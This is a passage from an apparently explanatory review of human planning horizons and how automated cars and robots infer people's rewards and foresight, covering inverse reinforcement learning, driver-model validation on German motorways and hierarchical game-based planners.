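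Thirty people each did about 400 trials, half with 2 seconds for each response and half with 700 milliseconds. The model that fitted both groups best combined two strategies: planning every stage, and planning one stage and using habit for the rest. Pure habit added nothing at the first choice. The people with 700 milliseconds relied less on planning every stage and more on planning one stage, although the difference in one-stage planning was not statistically significant after trials without a point.

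Someone who looked one stage ahead and counted everything later as zero would have had no preference between the first two pictures, because the first stage never gave a reward. People did have preferences, which followed the learned values. At least in this task, this is fairly direct evidence against the idea that people plan over a short horizon and ignore everything beyond it. Huys and colleagues had also let learned values replace the parts of a sequence that people didn't examine, but this did not improve their model's fit. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. Huys and colleagues' participants collected points at every move, so they had something to compare even if they stopped planning early, and the value of a box depended heavily on how many moves were left.

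On a familiar road, a commuter may move into the exit lane two kilometres early because doing so has worked out well before, without imagining the queue at the exit. The commuter searches only a few steps ahead, but the lane change serves a purpose that is minutes away. A robot that predicts only the next five steps therefore can't account for the driver giving up speed.

Habits also complicate the effect of expertise. Practice deepened search in four-in-a-row, but *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* derives the opposite effect from a theoretical model in which an agent searches further only when doing so might change its choice. Experience makes the agent's learned values more accurate, so further search is less likely to change its choice and it searches less. Both results can hold, because positions in a board game seldom repeat exactly,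 whereas a commuter drives through the same junction hundreds of times. Experienced drivers, then, probably search little and have good habits on familiar roads, but need more search at a strange junction, where their habits are least reliable.

People can adjust how much they rely on a habit even when they have very little time. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), participants had 600 milliseconds to respond in a task where a practised sequence of actions sometimes served the current goal and sometimes worked against it. The habit's influence varied with how often they had repeated the sequence, and at least half of the participants adjusted that influence depending on whether the habit suited the goal.

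### Depth that fits the problem

If thinking ahead takes effort, sensible people would do more of it when a problem requires it. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) tested this with a phone game in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*. Players had 60 seconds to trace a path through a grid that collected every gem without visiting any point twice. They could solve some grids by always going to the nearest gem, but others led to a dead end unless they planned up to eight gems ahead. The researchers analysed 65 people who had tried at least 80 of the 90 grids. They compared each person's path, up to the first time the person backtracked, with the paths of eight programs that planned from one to eight gems ahead.

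In every group of grids, the program that best matched people was the one with the smallest depth that could solve the grids. People seem to have planned one gem ahead when that was enough and further when it wasn't. The result is less surprising for the hard grids than for the easy ones. A program that plans too few gems ahead can't solve a hard grid, so anyone who solved one at the first attempt could only resemble a program that plans further. The participants were also the members of an original group of 160 who had stuck with a long series of puzzles, so they may have been keener planners than most people.

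Studies of other tasks have found similar results. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) derived the best planning strategies when each bit of thinking counts against the reward, and used mouse movements to track what people examined before choosing. People's strategies changed from task to task broadly as the derived ones did, with some systematic departures. Kool, Gershman and colleagues reported in 2017 that larger rewards made people plan more, but only where planning was likely to earn more than habit. Estimates vary even for chess experts. Eluchans and colleagues cite classic studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another with a figure of 13.8 for grandmasters.

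In traffic, the risk of a crash gives people good reason to think ahead, but a merge may leave them only a second or two to do it. None of these experiments involved real danger, and in all of them the situation stayed the same while people thought.

### Horizons in seconds

A move in a board game is also very different from a step in a robot's planner. Five moves in four-in-a-row are five separate decisions, and the equivalent on a motorway might be to pull out, pass a lorry, move back, slow down and take the exit. A finding that people search four to six moves deep therefore does not support setting $N = 5$ in a controller that updates ten times a second.

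Studies of movement give estimates in seconds, a unit that a robot can use. Land and Lee (1994), in *Where We Look When We Steer*, recorded drivers' eyes on a winding road. The drivers looked for the point on the inside edge of each bend where their line of sight just grazed the kerb, and found it one to two seconds before reaching the bend. Matthis, Yates and Hayhoe (2018), in *Gaze and the Control of Foot Placement When Walking in Natural Terrain*, found that walkers on paths of varying roughness kept looking about 1.5 seconds ahead.

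People may look further ahead than they need to. Matthis and Fajen (2013), in *Humans Exploit the Biomechanics of Bipedal Gait during Visually Guided Walking over Complex Terrain*, limited how much of the ground ahead people could see. Walkers who could see two step lengths ahead chose footholds that let them walk as efficiently as with an unlimited view. So for placing the feet, planning roughly a second ahead works almost as well as planning further.

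These numbers are close to the horizons in many robot planners, and they make a short horizon plausible for fine control, such as how a driver steers around a car that is edging over. They are little help in predicting which manoeuvre someone chooses. A hiker who plans two footsteps ahead may have picked the path that morning with a map, and a driver who looks 1.5 seconds into a bend is also following a route to work. People appear to plan on several timescales at once, as Fisac and colleagues' car did with its half-second and five-second planners. An engineer therefore has to match the horizon to the behaviour being predicted.

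### Taking an object from a robot

The shortest possible horizon, a single step, is best known from its use in robots that hand things to people. Dragan describes a study in which people took an object from a robot and put it down at a goal position. The robot chose how to hold the object, and the person chose how to grasp it. Both had the same reward, the person's physical comfort, so there was no conflict of interest as there is in merging. The robot assumed that the person would greedily choose the most comfortable grasp at the handover. It then picked the hold for which that grasp would cause the least discomfort over the whole task, including any twist of the arm or change of grip needed to put the object down.

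Some invented costs for a mug show the reasoning. Each cell gives the discomfort of taking the mug and then of placing it.

| | Take it by the handle | Take it by the rim |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot uses hold A** | 2, then 1 | 1, then 6 |
| **Robot uses hold B** | 3, then 1 | 4, then 6 |

A robot that expects people to plan ahead uses hold A, since a person who takes the handle has a total cost of 3. A greedy person takes the rim instead, because its immediate cost is 1 rather than 2, and ends up with a total cost of 7. With hold B, the handle is both more comfortable to grasp and better for placing, so greedy and farsighted people both take it, at a total cost of 4. Compared with hold A, hold B raises the total cost by 1 for a farsighted person and lowers it by 3 for a greedy one, so it is better on average if more than a quarter of people are greedy.

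The researchers used a probabilistic version of the model, in which people usually but not always take the most comfortable grasp. In simulation and in a user study, the robot's choice of hold led people to better grasps. This shows that the method is useful, but it is weak evidence that people are greedy, because everyone takes the handle when the robot uses hold B, however far ahead they plan. Only a hold like A, where comfort now and comfort later conflict, can distinguish greedy people from those who plan ahead.

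Older experiments on grasping deliberately set a comfortable first grip against a comfortable finish, and people often planned ahead. In *Constraints for Action Selection*, Rosenbaum, Marchak and colleagues (1990) asked people to pick up a horizontal bar and stand it on one end. When the usual overhand grip would have left the hand twisted at the finish, people started with a less comfortable underhand grip. Waiters do something similar when they pick up an upturned glass with the thumb pointing down so that they can set it upright. These movements are familiar, and the bar lay still until the person was ready. Someone who takes an unfamiliar object from a moving robot arm has less time and less practice, so a short-horizon model may fit better there.

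How far ahead people plan matters when a robot learns from what they do. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues have the robot present objects in different positions and estimate what a person finds comfortable from how the person takes them. If such a robot assumed that people consider only their comfort while taking the object, and the person had accepted an awkward grip to make placing it easier, the robot would conclude that the person finds that grip comfortable.

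## Inferring a person's reward and horizon from behaviour

The short-horizon model requires a person's reward function and horizon to predict their behaviour. We were given both in the truck example, but a robot on a real road sees only where people steer and when they brake. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function that best explains such behaviour. Most versions assume the horizon is known, so an error in the horizon can cause an error in the inferred reward.

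### Learning a reward from demonstrations

If people always chose the best action, their behaviour would reveal little about their rewards. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that even a reward of zero everywhere can explain what someone does, because it makes all actions equally good. Assuming that people are noisily rational removes this solution. A driver with no preferences would steer at random, so a recording of someone staying in their lane for a minute makes the zero reward extremely improbable.

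Sadigh writes the probability that a driver with reward weights $\theta_H$ takes the actions $\mathbf{u}_H$ as

$$P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid x, \mathbf{u}_R, \theta_H) = \frac{\exp R_H(x, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H; \theta_H)}{\int \exp R_H(x, \mathbf{u}_R, \tilde{\mathbf{u}}_H; \theta_H)\, d\tilde{\mathbf{u}}_H}.$$

The numerator depends on the actions the driver took, and the denominator adds up the same quantity over everything they could have done. She searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. The formula has no separate $\beta$, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The learned weights therefore combine how much a driver cares about something with how consistently they act on it.

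The recordings came from one person driving among automated cars that followed precomputed routes. Those cars never reacted, so the driver had nothing to gain by trying to influence them. This suits a model in which the driver takes the robot's plan as fixed. It also means the recordings can't show whether the driver would have tried to influence a car that gave way.

The denominator of the formula is hard to compute because it sums over every possible plan. With two controls and five steps, a driver's plan consists of ten numbers. If each can take only seven values, the sum has about 282 million terms, and the search has to repeat it for every set of weights it tries.

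### Comparing a path with its neighbours

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid the sum by looking only at the reward close to the path the person took. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the total reward with respect to the person's actions, and $\mathbf{A}$ the matrix of its second derivatives, both measured at the observed actions. For a nearby plan $\tilde{\mathbf{u}}$,

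$$R(\tilde{\mathbf{u}}) \approx R(\mathbf{u}) + (\tilde{\mathbf{u}} - \mathbf{u})^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{g} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde{\mathbf{u}} - \mathbf{u})^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{A}(\tilde{\mathbf{u}} - \mathbf{u}).$$

The exponential of this expression is a bell curve, and the integral of a bell curve has a known formula. Substituting it into the bottom line gives

$$\log P(\mathbf{u}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{g}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{g} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|-\mathbf{A}| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

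where $d$ is the number of values in the plan. The first term is zero if the path lies exactly at a peak of the reward, and negative if the person could have done better by shifting slightly. The second term is larger when the peak is sharper, because a sharp peak makes the observed path stand out from its neighbours.

The quadratic merging example illustrates both terms. Suppose the robot car moves over by 1 metre and the driver shifts by 0.75 metres. The robot must infer whether this driver's weight on crowding is 3, as for the responsive driver, or 1/3, as for the unresponsive one.

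| | Weight 3 | Weight ⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradient at the observed shift** | 0 | −1.33 |
| **Second derivative** | −8 | −2.67 |
| **Log-likelihood** | 0.12 | −0.76 |

The difference of 0.88 makes the observation about 2.4 times as probable under the weight of 3. Less than half of the difference comes from the gradient. The rest comes from the curvature, because in the model a driver with the larger weight acts more precisely. The formula is exact here because the reward is quadratic.

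Levine and Koltun's method requires only that the person's path be better than small variations on it. They describe a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. A method that assumes the whole route is optimal would have to fit a reward that makes the poor route optimal. In their simulated navigation task, the new method recovered the correct behaviour from examples of this kind, while two earlier methods never did, however many examples they had. Local optimality is different from a short horizon, because a locally optimal driver may have planned the entire trip but has compared it only with trips that are nearly the same.

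Levine and Koltun also learned rewards from 13-second recordings of people driving in a simulator in three styles. Paths planned with the learned reward for aggressive driving averaged 158.1 kilometres per hour, compared with 158.2 in recordings set aside for testing. The match was worse for tailgating, where the planned paths averaged 97.5 kilometres per hour and the recordings averaged 115.3.

The approximation can miss information because it ignores distant alternatives. Suppose a driver could either brake for a merging car or speed up to close the gap. If the driver brakes, the approximation compares that choice with braking slightly more or less, but not with speeding up. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that local optimality holds in real traffic. They generate a limited set of candidate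 paths, including lane changes and different speeds, and replace the integral with a sum over the set. This compares real alternatives, provided that the set includes the ones the driver was considering.

Researchers learned a separate reward function for each driver in NGSIM, a collection of recordings of American motorway traffic. These functions predicted the drivers' paths better than one reward function for everybody. Predictions also depended on forecasting how nearby cars would slow down in response to each candidate path, so a driver's reward is hard to estimate without a model of the people around them. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes another variant that learns one set of rewards for drivers' intentions and another for the paths they follow.

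### Cutting recordings to the length of the horizon

An engineer who treats a long recording as a single plan can badly misestimate the reward of a driver who plans only five steps ahead. Suppose the driver behind the slow truck stays there for 100 steps. Pulling out at the start would have lost the driver 4 points, then gained $g$ points on each of the remaining 98 steps. A driver who planned over all 100 steps would stay only if $g$ were below about 0.04, so the engineer concludes that this driver hardly cares about speed. A driver who plans five steps ahead would stay as long as $3g$ were less than 4, and the true value of $g$, 1, meets that condition.

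The engineer should therefore cut the recording into pieces as long as the horizon and treat each piece as one plan. This also saves computation, because the work in Levine and Koltun's basic method grows with the cube of the path's length. One path of 130 steps takes 676 times as much work as 26 pieces of five steps. The work in their faster version grows only in proportion to the length, but that version uses a simplified model of the car's motion.

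A cut between pieces can separate an action from the benefit that justified it. Suppose a driver with a horizon of seven steps pulls out as soon as a gap opens, in the fourth step of a seven-step piece. The rewards in that piece are 0, 0, 0, −3, −1, +1 and +1, which total −2. Pulling out looks like a mistake because the next three steps of gain, which the driver had counted, fall in the next piece. Starting a new, overlapping piece at every step and scoring only its first action would be closer to receding-horizon planning.

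### Learning while the encounter lasts

Demonstrations show a driver's behaviour from beginning to end, but a car that is trying to merge has seen only the beginning. If the driver plans over the whole encounter, the first few actions make sense only in light of what comes later. Dragan gives the probability of the actions up to step $t$ as an average over everything the driver might do afterwards:

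$$P(\mathbf{u}_H^{0:t} \mid x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \theta_H) = \int P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \theta_H)\, d\mathbf{u}_H^{t+1:T}.$$

With seven possible actions per step, a driver observed for five steps of a 20-step encounter could finish it in 4.7 trillion ways. Averaging over the possible endings is manageable when the robot only needs to infer which of a few goals the person is heading for, because it can estimate how well the person could still reach each one. Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 people and a robot shared out a set of targets to visit. A robot that inferred people's next targets did better than one that only replanned after people reached each target.

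A driver's reward weights are continuous and there are several of them, so the average is much harder to compute. The short horizon removes the need for it. If the driver plans five steps ahead, five observed actions make up a complete plan, and the robot can update its probabilities directly:

$$b'(\theta_H) \propto b(\theta_H)\, P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \theta_H).$$

If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the robot gets its first piece of evidence after half a second. Grouping drivers into a few styles keeps the list of possible $\theta_H$ short.

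This simplification depends on the driver planning only a short time ahead. Over half a second, a driver slowing down for an exit 20 seconds ahead seems to be making room for the robot. The robot then infers that the driver gives crowding a high weight, and may cut in front of someone who never meant to yield.

### How much a nudge reveals

Sadigh's probing car edged towards drivers because its objective included a reward for becoming more certain about them. The car must choose a nudge before it sees the reaction, so in Dragan's version of the objective it averages over the kinds of driver it might be facing. A perfect planner wouldn't need the extra reward, because it would account for how each observation could improve its later decisions and nudge only when the improvement outweighed the disadvantages of nudging. But this planning is intractable with continuous steering and braking, so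 the designer sets the weight of the certainty reward by hand.

Adding noise to the quadratic merging example shows why small nudges are poor tests. If $\beta = 1$, drivers' shifts scatter around their best response with a standard deviation of 35 centimetres for the responsive driver and 61 centimetres for the unresponsive one. Suppose the robot starts by assigning equal probability to the two types. The table gives the probability it then assigns to "responsive".

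| | Driver shifts by 75% of the car's move | Driver shifts by 25% of the car's move |
|---|---|---|
| **Car moves 0.4 m** | 65% | 60% |
| **Car moves 1.6 m** | 80% | 12% |

After the small nudge, the robot considers "responsive" more likely in both cases, because the two drivers' best responses differ by only 20 centimetres, less than the scatter, and either shift fits the steadier driver. Several small nudges would eventually reveal the difference. The large move distinguishes the two drivers at once, but if the driver is unresponsive, the robot scores 3 points lower than with the small nudge.

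The robots' estimates in the simulator study were also uncertain. When people were paying attention, the robots gave "attentive" an average probability of 0.66. That is odds of about two to one, which is weak support for pulling out in front of somebody.

The robot can also choose only among the explanations on its list. If the list contains only "attentive" and "distracted", the robot will probably classify an attentive driver who has decided not to yield as distracted. Dragan adds that people behave differently if they know that a robot is learning from them. She is referring to teaching, where people exaggerate to make a point, but a driver who knows the car is learning could also pretend to be distracted to make it back off.

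### How horizon and reward can be confused

So far we have assumed that the horizon is known. If it isn't, the same behaviour can come from a short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed or a more far-sighted one who cares less about it.

A driver who changes lanes to pass a truck loses 4 points of reward in total over the first two steps, then earns $g$ per step. A driver with horizon $N$ pulls out if $(N-2)g$ is greater than 4. Three drivers with different horizons and rewards can all stay behind the truck, because $(N-2)g$ is no more than 4 for each of them.

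| | Cost 4 | Cost 2.75 | Cost 4, plus 2 points at the seventh step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **N = 5, g = 1** | −1, stays | +0.25, changes | −1, stays |
| **N = 7, g = 0.5** | −1.5, stays | −0.25, stays | +0.5, changes |
| **N = 7, g = 0.6** | −1, stays | +0.25, changes | +1, changes |

Suppose the robot has watched the first driver stay and has fitted the second row to them. If the gap then widens and the cost falls to 2.75, the robot predicts that the driver will stay, but the driver pulls out. The robot could learn from this wrong prediction that the second row is wrong.

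However, changing the cost won't distinguish the first driver from the third, because $(N-2)g$ equals 3 for both. Noise doesn't help either. With $\beta = 1$, both pull out 27 per cent of the time at a cost of 4 and 56 per cent at 2.75, so the robot couldn't tell them apart even after a thousand such encounters.

The last column adds a reward that only the more far-sighted driver counts, such as the start of an exit lane. The first driver now pulls out 27 per cent of the time and the third 73 per cent, so about seven encounters, on average, would make one explanation 20 times as probable as the other. To learn someone's horizon, a robot therefore needs situations in which something good or bad lies just beyond the shorter of the horizons it is considering, rather than more hours of ordinary following behind trucks.

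### What a wrong horizon does to the reward

The problem is more general than this example. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work from 2018 to 2025 on how the same behaviour can result from many different pairs of reward function and planning process. To infer the reward, an engineer therefore has to assume something about how the person plans.

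In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study several people who share one reward function but discount the future at different rates, which they call having different planning horizons. They show that if the people are noisily rational and the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward function can reproduce everyone's behaviour, or exactly one can, apart from an added constant, and it may not be the true one.

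Two drivers behind trucks give a simpler example of both outcomes, with horizons in place of discount factors and no noise. Both gain $g = 1$ per step in the faster lane, and changing lanes costs 4. The driver with $N = 5$ would gain $3g$ within the horizon and stays, while the driver with $N = 7$ would gain $5g$ and pulls out. An engineer who knows the horizons can infer that $3g < 4 < 5g$, so $g$ lies between 0.8 and 1.33. If the engineer swaps the two horizons, $5g$ would have to be less than 4 and $3g$ more than 4, which is impossible, so the engineer can detect the mistake. But if the engineer assumes that both drivers look two steps further than they do, the conditions become $5g < 4 < 7g$. Values of $g$ between 0.57 and 0.8 then fit both choices perfectly, and the true value of 1 is ruled out.

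The second kind of mistake is more dangerous because it doesn't show up in the fit. Observing more people helps: in Yao and colleagues' experiments with more than two people, a single reward function could reproduce everyone's behaviour for only a small set of discount factors. But this method assumes that everyone has the same reward, and Huang and colleagues' results on motorway drivers suggest that people on the road do not.

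Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that assuming a horizon shorter than the true one often gives better reward estimates, and gives them faster. With a longer horizon, the same family of reward functions can generate a wider range of behaviour, which makes it easier to overfit to chance patterns in a small set of recordings. They propose learning the horizon together with the reward. But if a model with a one-second horizon predicts drivers best after ten minutes of data, the small dataset may be part of the reason, so the result is weak evidence that drivers look only one second ahead.

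### Estimating foresight along with the reward

Armstrong and colleagues, who first released their work in December 2024, estimate each person's foresight and goals together, from observations made during the encounter. They give every agent $i$ a discount factor $\gamma^i$ and a total cost

$$J^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\gamma^i)^t\, C^i(x_t, u_t;\, \theta^i),$$

where $C^i$ is the cost at each step and $\theta^i$ contains unknowns such as where the agent is going. At $\gamma^i = 1$ every step counts equally, and values above 1 are also possible, which would make later costs matter more.

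Their agents reach a Nash equilibrium in fixed plans rather than following a leader. The method starts with a guess at all the $\theta$ and $\gamma$ values. It solves for the equilibrium, using the conditions that hold at each agent's best plan, and compares the resulting paths with the observed ones. It then uses implicit differentiation, as Sadigh's planner does, to compute how the equilibrium would shift if the guesses changed slightly, and adjusts the guesses to reduce the mismatch. It repeats the solving, comparing and adjusting up to 500 times.

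Armstrong and colleagues report that this reduces error in the agents' paths by more than 33 per cent on average, compared with the same method when every discount factor is fixed at 1. This comparison shows the value of letting foresight vary, but does not test the method against a short-horizon model or a neural network. Part of the gain may also come from having more numbers to adjust than the baseline, which lets the model fit more paths.

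The comparison covers two scenes. In the first, two simulated delivery robots with deliberately short foresight cross paths over 2.5 seconds. The second is a real recording from a junction in Aachen, Germany, where two pedestrians cross while one car waits to turn and another sits behind it. The researchers added different amounts of artificial sensor noise to produce 2,500 versions of the observations. Because these all come from one encounter, they test whether the method copes with noise, but not whether it works in other encounters. In a third test, which had no baseline, a simulated car used the method to turn left among three other cars. It inferred their cost functions and foresight from the last 10 observations, planned the next 10 steps, and kept more than 6 metres away from them in all 50 runs.

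The foresight estimates are less certain than the improvement in paths suggests. In one run with the delivery robots, the method recovered the true discount factors to within 0.3 per cent. But when the researchers varied both factors and held everything else at its true value, the paths hardly changed as long as the two factors were similar and above about 0.5. They had to add a small penalty that pulled the estimates towards 1, the value for a far-sighted agent. A robot can therefore predict paths well without knowing how far ahead the other agents look. Not knowing this becomes a problem when the situation changes, as it did for the drivers behind the truck.

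### Horizons that change with the situation

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that people may look further ahead in heavy traffic than on an empty road. Kim and colleagues built a method that allows for this. It learns one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up that reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned terminal value for everything after that. A second model estimates how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

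They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. The pedestrian policies had horizons of 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, and the motorway policies had horizons between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the person's in episodes not used for training.

| | Crossing on foot | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
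| **Full horizon** | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| **One fixed depth** | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| **Mixture of depths, fixed within an episode** | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| **Mixture that changes with the situation** | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| **Direct imitation, no reward function** | 68.9% | 79.4% |

For pedestrians, most of the improvement over the full horizon came with switching to a single limited depth. For drivers, letting the mixture change with the situation made the largest difference. The full-horizon method also represented the reward differently, so the first step in the table isn't purely an effect of the horizon.

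Direct imitation predicted people's actions best. It copies what people do without modelling their reasons, so it has less information to use when circumstances change. Yao and colleagues point out that a learned reward function can carry over to similar tasks. This matters when a robot is about to try a manoeuvre people haven't seen.

The full-horizon and mixed-depth methods produced fairly similar rewards here, although in theory a wrong horizon can distort the reward. The two sets of rewards correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. When Kim and colleagues ran the same method twice from different random starting points, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.88, so changing the assumption about planning altered the reward little more than rerunning the program did. The learned terminal values may explain part of this, because every policy still took the later future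 into account.

The inferred depths are harder to trust. Near a vehicle, the method gave more weight to shallow policies for pedestrians and to deep ones for drivers. This could reflect a real difference between stepping off a kerb and planning to overtake, but the change in drivers' estimated depth was only weakly reproducible between runs. More anxious pedestrians showed less variation in depth, though the relationship was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for people's task scores. Kim and colleagues suggest a more direct test: putting the same person under time pressure to see whether the estimated depth changes.

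## Where short-horizon predictions fail and what repairs them

Most tests of the short-horizon model put a robot in a simulator and check whether its manoeuvres work. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) tested the driver model by itself. They rebuilt it from the published mathematics and code of Sadigh's planner, then checked whether it drove as people do on real motorways.

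### Drivers on German motorways

The recordings came from drones above six stretches of German motorway, so the drivers didn't know they were being observed. Each stretch is about 400 metres long, and a car stays in view for about 14 seconds on average. Siebinga and colleagues extracted 5,581 moves of one lane to the left. They left out moves to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model's reward function doesn't include that rule.

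The reward function had four terms: keeping to a preferred speed, staying in the middle of a lane, staying on the road, and keeping away from other vehicles. The researchers fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change, using Levine and Koltun's approximation. The fit failed in 2,302 cases, nearly always because the procedure was moving towards weights that rewarded drivers for departing from their preferred speed. The researchers had used each driver's highest recorded speed as their preferred speed, so a driver who spent most of the recording below it may have seemed to dislike it.

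They then placed each of the 3,279 fitted models at the start of the lane change it had been fitted to and ran it for as long as the person had driven. They also gave each model the exact future paths of the vehicles in adjacent lanes. These were about the easiest conditions possible, since the situation was not new and the model did not have to predict the traffic.

| What the fitted model did | Cases | Share |
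|---|---|---|
| **Changed lanes** | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| **Collided** | 875 | 26.7% |
| **Stayed behind the vehicle in front** | 593 | 18.1% |
| **Left the road** | 493 | 15.0% |

All the people had changed lanes without a collision. If failed fits also count as failures, the model reproduced only 24 per cent of the original lane changes. In the table, a lane change after which the model hit another vehicle counts as a collision.

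The models that changed lanes did so later than people do. *Time to collision* is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. When they crossed into the new lane, its inverse averaged 0.19 per second for people and 0.47 for the models, which corresponds to collisions about 5 and 2 seconds away. The models that stayed in their lane tailgated the vehicle in front, whereas people drift back and forth around a comfortable gap.

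A robot using these predictions might speed up beside a driver who is about to pull out, because it predicts they will stay in their lane, or hang back needlessly from a driver it wrongly predicts will be aggressive. Siebinga and colleagues did not connect the model to a robot, so they couldn't measure how much harm such mistakes would do. Their test was harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because it let errors build up over a whole recording, while a receding-horizon planner starts each prediction from the driver's real position. But accumulated error can't fully explain the failures, because the model failed to reproduce the same few seconds of driving it had learned from.

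### Too short a horizon or the wrong reward

The model planned five steps ahead, as in the original work. The recordings have 25 frames per second, so five steps lasted 0.2 seconds, in which a car at the average speed travels about 6 metres. Sadigh's planner looked ahead half a second.

When the researchers examined a sample of the failures, they found some that no choice of weights could have prevented. In one example, a driver moves into a slow, crowded left lane to overtake a truck further ahead. The driver immediately loses speed and gets closer to other cars, and benefits only after passing the truck. Over the model's 0.2-second horizon the move brings only losses, so the model never predicts it.

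Siebinga and colleagues attribute more of the failure to the reward function, particularly its collision-avoidance term, which penalises closeness to another vehicle regardless of either vehicle's speed. A person who moves into a gap in the left lane enters the penalised area around another car. The shape of that area is fixed, so the fitting procedure can explain the person's choice only by giving the penalty a small weight. Even with that weight, the penalty slightly favours staying out of the area, so the model stays in the right-hand lane. It then runs into the vehicle in front because the penalty is too small to prevent the collision. They argue that more data would improve the weights but wouldn't fix this fault, and recommend replacing distance with a measure that drivers are known to use, such as time to collision.

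Distance and time to collision can disagree as measures. A driver 20 metres behind a car travelling at the same speed is not getting any closer to it. If that car were 5 metres per second slower, the driver would hit it in four seconds. A penalty based on distance is the same in both cases, while one based on time to collision applies only when the gap is closing.

This example suggests that the horizon and the reward are not separate causes. A reward term based on time to collision makes a possible crash four seconds away affect the driver's reward now, so it partly serves as a terminal value. A longer horizon could also have changed the fitted weights. If the fit had included the later benefit of overtaking, it could have accounted for a driver accepting a tight gap without assigning a very small penalty to crashes.

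Siebinga and colleagues identified the causes by examining individual cases rather than by changing one cause at a time, and they left longer horizons to future work. Their results are strong evidence that this reward function fails with a horizon of 0.2 seconds. To find out how much the short horizon and the collision term each contribute to the failure, someone would have to rerun the same lane changes with a longer horizon, with a better collision term, and with both.

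### Adding a long, coarse plan

The simplest way to lengthen a horizon is to add more steps to the detailed plan, but Fisac and colleagues found that even a two-second plan took too long to compute for real driving. Their hierarchical planner instead plans half a second in detail and adds the value of a five-second game that uses a much simpler description of the road.

A full description of two cars takes eight numbers, because each car needs two for position, one for heading and one for speed. If each number could take 20 values, a table of all possible situations would have 25.6 billion entries. The simplest version of the game keeps three numbers: the distance between the cars along the road, the difference in their speeds, and the robot's position across the road. Its table has about 74,000 entries. Another version also lets the human-driven car change lanes, which adds a fourth number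 and brings the table to about 227,000 entries. The computer fills in the table beforehand, so on the road the detailed planner only has to look up the value of the situation in which each candidate plan ends.

Fisac and colleagues compared the planners in three simulated tasks, in which the robot was rewarded for being in the left lane and for being ahead of the human driver.

| Task | Half-second plan alone | With the value of the five-second game |
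|---|---|---|
| **Merge left, starting ahead of the driver** | Merges slowly | Merges quickly |
| **Merge left, starting behind the driver** | Overtakes but stays in the right lane | Overtakes and merges |
| **Overtake, starting in the driver's lane** | Speeds up, then brakes and stays behind | Overtakes and moves back in |

The benefit is largest when the robot has to complete one stage of a manoeuvre before it can gain from the next. In the overtaking task, the robot reached almost 40 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour), about 5 metres per second above its target speed. This was worthwhile under its reward function, although a passenger might prefer to travel more slowly.

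The method's main drawback is that engineers would need to compute a separate table for each kind of road layout. The computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, so the researchers considered only two. Simplifying assumptions also limit where each table applies. This one assumes a straight motorway and a human driver travelling at about 30 metres per second. The comparison shows that the game's values help a robot choose its own actions, but it provides no evidence that people think five seconds ahead, because the driver was simulated.

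*Human-robot interaction for truck platooning using hierarchical dynamic games* (Stefansson, Fisac and colleagues) tests the method with a person driving. Four partly automated trucks aim to stay 9 metres apart to reduce air resistance. While overtaking them, a person in a simulator learns that a car is coming the wrong way down the overtaking lane, so they need to squeeze in between two trucks. The truck just behind the driver's car predicts what the driver will do. It plans half a second in detail and up to five more seconds coarsely. If it forecasts a head-on collision within that time, it ends the coarse plan at the moment of the collision and adds a large penalty if the driver is still in the overtaking lane.

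With the long plan, the truck braked early and opened a wide gap before the driver needed it. With only the half-second plan, the truck started to brake when the driver was already moving across. In another run, where the driver had to brake hard to reach the gap, the truck with the half-second plan almost hit them. When there was no oncoming car, the truck with the long plan closed its gap slightly to discourage the driver from cutting in. If the driver merged anyway, both trucks made room.

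These are individual runs without statistics. The researchers recorded the driver's path with the long-horizon truck and replayed it against the short-horizon truck, so the driver in the replay couldn't react when a gap didn't open. They report similar behaviour when they recorded the path with the short-horizon truck instead. This makes the comparison fairer, but the replayed driver still couldn't respond.

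Stefansson and colleagues also had to give the truck a large penalty for a crash between the driver and the oncoming car. Without it, they warn, the truck might close the gap to block the driver. Looking further ahead makes a robot better at pursuing whatever its reward function contains, so if that function leaves out the driver's safety, the robot may obstruct the driver sooner.

### Replanning when people do something else

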